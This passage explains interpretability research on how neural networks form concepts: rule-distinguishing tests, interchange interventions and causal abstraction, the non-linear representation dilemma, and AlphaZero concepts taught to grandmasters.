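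Ordinary training can produce tidier networks under the right conditions. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the Picbreeder network's pattern of connections but retrained most of its weights from random values, and some neurons developed symmetrical patterns. They also repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained the rest, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns more regular. They then measured the share of weights they could change slightly with an AI model still recognising the object. Networks shrunk by three standard methods scored zero, while theirs scored above zero on all three test pictures. The best number of layers varied from picture to picture. The fractures therefore depend at least partly on the network's design and not just on the training method.

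A tidy drawing of a skull is little evidence of whether fractures make a network worse at new problems, because the networks that make these drawings have no unseen inputs to get wrong. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that the harm from fractures should appear after interventions, when two representations that agree on every ordinary observation can give different answers.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Are UFOs Real?*. They trained one network on division mod 97 and a second to compress the first one's activity, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to compress. Regular patterns compress well, so this should discourage fractures. With this reward and weight decay together, a typical network grokked in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with weight decay alone. The comparison network also learned the whole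 division table in the end. Two of the researchers had worked on the original fracture study, so this is not an independent test.

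## How can a test tell a missing rule from a rule over unfamiliar categories?

A test can tell a missing rule from a rule over unfamiliar categories by comparing a network's mistakes with those another rule would produce. If the network follows an unfamiliar rule, that rule will predict its answers, including the wrong ones. If the network has no general rule, no rule will keep predicting its answers to new inputs. The number of mistakes alone can't distinguish these cases, as the example of prime numbers and last digits showed.

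### Inputs on which two rules disagree

Suppose a network learns to pick out plural nouns. Its training examples are "cats", "dogs" and "cars", labelled "yes", and "cat", "dog" and "car", labelled "no". It might sort words by whether they are plural or by whether they end in s. We can design a test to find out:

1. Name at least two candidate state maps. Here, one map has the states "plural" and "not plural", and the other has "ends in s" and "does not end in s".
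2. Choose inputs for which the candidates predict different answers. "Bus" ends in s but is not plural, and "mice" is plural but does not end in s.
3. Check whether one candidate predicts the network's answers to these inputs, including its mistakes.

If the candidates are φ₁ and φ₂, with answers given by g₁ and g₂, a useful test input x is one for which

g₁(φ₁(x)) ≠ g₂(φ₂(x))

When the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", each answer to such an input agrees with exactly one of the two rules. A network that gets all 20 of these words wrong has therefore followed the final-s rule every time, which random guessing would do about once in a million attempts. So on these words, a score of 0% is much better evidence of a rule than a score of 50%.

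The test needs words like "bus" as well as words like "mice". A network that answers "no" to every new word and a network with the final-s rule would both get "mice", "geese" and "children" wrong, but only the network with the final-s rule would get "bus" wrong.

In the table, each word stands for a group of new words of the same type, and "mixed" means that the network accepts some words in the group and rejects others:

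| "Cats" | "Cat" | "Bus" | "Mice" | What the pattern shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | yes | The network sorts by plural, or by a rule that agrees with it on all these words |
| yes | no | yes | no | It sorts by final s, or by a rule that agrees with that one on all these words |
| yes | no | yes | yes | It accepts a word for either reason |
| no | no | no | no | It gives every new word the same answer, as a lookup table with a default answer would |
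| yes | no | mixed | mixed | Neither candidate fits, so it may combine them unreliably or follow a third rule |
| mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | It may be guessing, or its rule may have little to do with either candidate |

Charton's greatest-common-divisor models are a real example of the second pattern, because they made exactly the mistakes that a rule about final digits predicts.

### When nobody has thought of the right rule

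The "mixed" patterns are the hardest to interpret. Suppose the network accepts "his", "sings" and "princess" but rejects "bus", "glass", "lens", "mice", "geese" and "children". The plural rule predicts three of these nine answers and the final-s rule predicts six, so the network appears to have no consistent rule.

But one rule predicts all nine. It accepts a word that ends in s and is still a word when that s is removed. It accepts "his" and "princess", which become "hi" and "princes", but rejects "bus", which becomes "bu". This rule also fits the training examples, since "cats" becomes "cat". A tester who had only considered the plural and final-s rules would have missed it. The inductive bias probe has the same limitation, because it only tests states that someone has proposed.

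Failing to find a rule therefore never proves that there isn't one. But we can't just accept whatever rule fits the answers. Nine words can be answered "yes" or "no" in 512 different ways, and every one of them fits some rule, even if that rule is just a list of the words to accept. If we can choose the rule after we see the answers, even random answers will count as following one.

The solution is to choose the rule before testing it on new words. The rule about removing the s predicts that the network will accept "caress" and reject "careless", a difference that the list of accepted words gives no reason to expect. If the rule predicts 20 new answers correctly, luck is again a very unlikely explanation, however strange the rule is.

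### Swapping activity inside a network

Two different rules can give matching answers on every possible input, and then no test of a network's answers can show which one it uses. Psychologists study abstract thought with a task that such rules can solve. The task presents two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" if they match within only one. So the answer is "yes" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "no" for (A, B, C, C). People and chimpanzees can learn the task, but other primates and pigeons so far have not.

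One way to solve the task is to check whether each pair matches, then compare the two results. Another is to keep a copy of the first object and work out everything else in a single step. Both methods always give the right answer, so a researcher has to look at the intermediate steps to find out which one a network uses.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe what it takes for a network to carry out a proposed algorithm. The algorithm must be a causal abstraction of the network. This means that we can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables in such a way that interventions have matching effects. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. If τ translates states and ω translates interventions, then

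τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i)

So intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

Researchers usually test this with an interchange intervention, which copies activity from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (A, A, B, B). The answer is "yes".
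2. Run it on a source input, such as (C, D, E, F). The answer is also "yes".
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activity that supposedly represents "the first pair matches" with the activity from the source run.
4. Compare the new answer with the algorithm's. The first pair now counts as different and the second still counts as the same, so the algorithm's answer is "no".

Both original runs end in "yes", so the network can't produce this "no" just because the researcher has copied over a finished answer. The choice of source input can also separate two accounts of what the copied activity represents:

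| Source input | Prediction if the activity represents "the first pair matches" | Prediction if it represents the first object |
|---|---|---|
| (C, D, E, F) | no | no |
| (C, C, E, F) | yes | no |

With (C, C, E, F), the first pair still counts as matching, so the answer stays "yes". But if the activity represents the first object, the swap turns the base input into (C, A, B, B), and the answer becomes "no". This applies the design of the "bus" and "mice" test to the inside of a network.

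The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

### Why the network's space has to be rotated

Networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two neurons. It receives two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only if both are 1:

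neuron 1 = 0.94a − 0.34b

neuron 2 = 0.34a + 0.94b

answer "yes" if neuron 1 + neuron 2 is more than 1.8

The network is always right. When both inputs are 1, the neurons are at 0.60 and 1.28, a total of 1.88. All other inputs give a total below 1.8.

Suppose the base input is a = 0, b = 1 and the source input is a = 1, b = 1. If we copy only the value of a into the base input, a and b are both 1, so the answer should be "yes". If we instead copy neuron 1, which depends mostly on a, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer is "no". The swap fails because neuron 1 also depends partly on b.

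The network does represent a and b separately, but as combinations of neurons:

a = 0.94 × neuron 1 + 0.34 × neuron 2

b = −0.34 × neuron 1 + 0.94 × neuron 2

If we copy the first combination and convert back to neurons, we get 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "yes", as predicted. Geometrically, we have rotated the space of activity by 20 degrees. The neurons are like north and east in a city whose streets run at an angle to both, so walking along any street changes both how far north and how far east you are.

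In a larger network, nobody knows the right angles in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues used training to adjust the rotation until the swaps had the predicted effects, without changing the network's own weights.

They applied this to a three-layer network that solved the equality task perfectly, even for objects it had not seen in training. These are the best scores in its first layer, where about 0.5 would be chance:

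| What the algorithm keeps track of | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| The first object | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The network therefore seems to check whether each pair matches and then compare the results, which is how many psychologists think people do it. The researchers also looked for a record of the first object within the activity for "the first pair matches". That score was about 0.51, so the network had kept the relation and not just the objects. These scores could be too high because they come from the same swaps that the program used to find the rotation, but later researchers found much the same pattern when they scored a similar network on new swaps.

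A model can get a perfect score for a category that it has not formed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "a man is talking to someone in a taxi", because every taxi is a car. The swaps gave a perfect score for a variable that represents whether one word implies the other. But the researchers could split the activity matched to that variable into one part for each word, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. At that point, the model had stored the two words but had not yet formed the relation between them.

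Swaps can also put a network into states that no ordinary input produces. In the two-neuron example, copying neuron 1 gives 0.60 and 0.94, which none of the four inputs produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common methods, including the rotation method, push real networks into unusual states, even when the swaps have the predicted effects. The network's answer in such a state may not show how it handles real inputs.

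### Why an unrestricted translation proves too much

A rotation is a very limited kind of translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when researchers allow any one-to-one translation, including non-linear ones that bend and stretch the space of activity. They proved that almost any network then matches almost any algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem applies under five conditions:

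- The possible inputs can be listed, as all sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for many real networks, although some networks break them.

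This result is possible because many swaps create a combination of values that no real input produces, and an unrestricted translation can handle each combination separately, like a lookup table. It can convert each one into whichever internal state leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The score then depends on the translation and provides little evidence about the network. This is the same problem as choosing a rule for the nine words after seeing the answers.

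The experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. On the equality task, when the translation was a rotation, scores fell sharply by the third layer, and this drop had seemed to show where the network uses each variable. With non-linear translations, scores were nearly perfect in every layer, and they were above 80% even for untrained networks with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models had learned the task. But with a non-linear translation, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before training, when their weights were random.

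The complexity of the translation clearly affected the scores for the largest model, which started to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex translation gave nearly perfect scores from the start of training, but the scores with a linear translation, the kind that includes rotations, rose roughly as the model learned. The linear scores therefore look more informative. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally, and the linear scores were sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

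The non-linear translations failed for one algorithm, the one that keeps a copy of the first object. They never scored much above 50%, although the theorem implies that a suitable translation exists. The researchers think the translations they tried were not complex enough.

This objection applies equally to claims about human and non-human categories. With enough freedom in how to interpret an untrained network, a researcher could find the concept of "same" in it, or just as convincingly find a concept that no person has.

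### Replies to the objection

The simplest reply is to allow only linear translations. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers have found many variables in language models with linear translations, and that they knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that was stored non-linearly. But small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence store it non-linearly, with the direction of the activity representing the symbol and its size representing the position. Allowing only linear translations makes a test less likely to find a rule that isn't there, but the test would miss a rule that depends on a representation like this. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction only when researchers have a reason to expect linear representations.

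A better reply is to test the translation on new cases. The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a translation on sentences with names absent from its training data, it scored low.

However, the new cases have to differ enough from the training data. The non-linear translations worked on new inputs from the same source as their training data, so an ordinary held-out test did not expose them. Testing them on unfamiliar names did, just as testing on scans from new hospitals exposed the network that had learned to recognise metal tokens.

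Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any object counts as running almost any program if we can match its physical states to the program's steps however we like. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to accept that a network carries out an algorithm in this minimal sense, because the translation gives researchers a way to control the network. But they argue that the algorithm is a good explanation only if it helps us predict what the network will do in new situations.

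A child might solve the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by checking whether each pair matches, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also solve it with arrows. If the child fails, we should conclude that the original test did not show a general concept of "same". The child might have a narrower concept that covers only shapes and faces.

Some evidence suggests that variables found inside language models allow predictions of this kind. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used such variables to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. In one task, the model judged whether a price fell between two numbers, and the unfamiliar inputs could change details such as the currency. On unfamiliar inputs, variables that played a causal role in the model's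 answers predicted its mistakes better than features chosen without regard to their causal role. This supports the view that a linear translation can find something the network uses. It doesn't show that the variable is the only one that fits, and Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for evidence that several algorithms can match the same network.

### Finding a concept without naming it first

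Swaps can only test an algorithm that someone has proposed, and people naturally propose algorithms that use human concepts. To find a non-human concept, researchers need a method that starts from the network. Chess is a good place to try this because people have written down much of what they know about it, and the best programs play far better than any person.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* accurately predicted many human chess concepts from the program's activity. But a network may also use other concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only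 50–65% in its deeper ones. The fall suggests that the deeper layers represent positions differently from people, but it does not reveal which categories they use.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and then tried to teach them to some of the world's best chess players.

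AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so each position comes with a best line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction v in the network's activity that is more strongly present along the best line. If z⁺ is the activity at step t of the best line and z⁻ is the activity at the same step of a worse one, then

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step t

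Many directions meet this condition, so a program picked the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. The inequality is reversed for concepts that a plan is meant to avoid, such as losing a piece. None of these steps required anyone to name a concept.

The researchers then kept only the directions that passed two tests:

- **Another network could learn the concept.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
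- **The concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.** They checked whether they could reconstruct the direction more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

The earlier version of AlphaZero learned a concept faster from positions that shared it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This is evidence that the positions have something general in common. But positions chosen for a concept also led to more improvement on random positions, so they may partly have been better training for chess in general.

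### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, with no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

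| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero planned to attack with the bishop first, so that Black would push a pawn, and only then retreat to the same square. The pawn push exposes Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Players normally learn to avoid that trade, and it would lose here without the pawn push.

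Chess players already knew some of this concept's plans, such as provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The grandmaster who studied the concept described another plan as useful but "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues can describe the individual plans, but admit it is hard to say exactly what a concept's puzzles have in common.

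The study is a stronger test for a non-human category than a list of surprising moves, because the solutions to some of a concept's puzzles should help players solve the others only if the puzzles have something in common. But the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The players may have learned to look for strange moves in general, or the later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants.

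The method also favours concepts that people can learn. It removed those that another network could not learn from examples, and the players were exceptionally good at learning from chess positions. The results are therefore evidence that AlphaZero has concepts that people have overlooked but can partly learn. They provide little evidence about whether it also has concepts that no one could grasp.

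### New words for machine concepts

A concept that people have overlooked probably has no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words for such concepts, and for precise human concepts they want to convey to machines. If researchers use only existing words, they may describe a network's category by the nearest human one and miss the difference. In the plural example, they might say the network looks for a final s and treat its rejection of "bus" as a mistake.

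A useful new word has to apply in many situations but still convey something precise. A word for one particular queen sacrifice would rarely be useful, and a word for "good chess" would not help anyone choose a move.

Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea by teaching language models new words. One word let users control the length of a model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. People already have the concepts of length and variety, so these results show that a new word can help people control a model, but not that it can teach them a concept they lack. To test that, researchers could teach people a new word using examples of a network's category, then ask them to predict how the network will sort inputs that are new to both them and the network.
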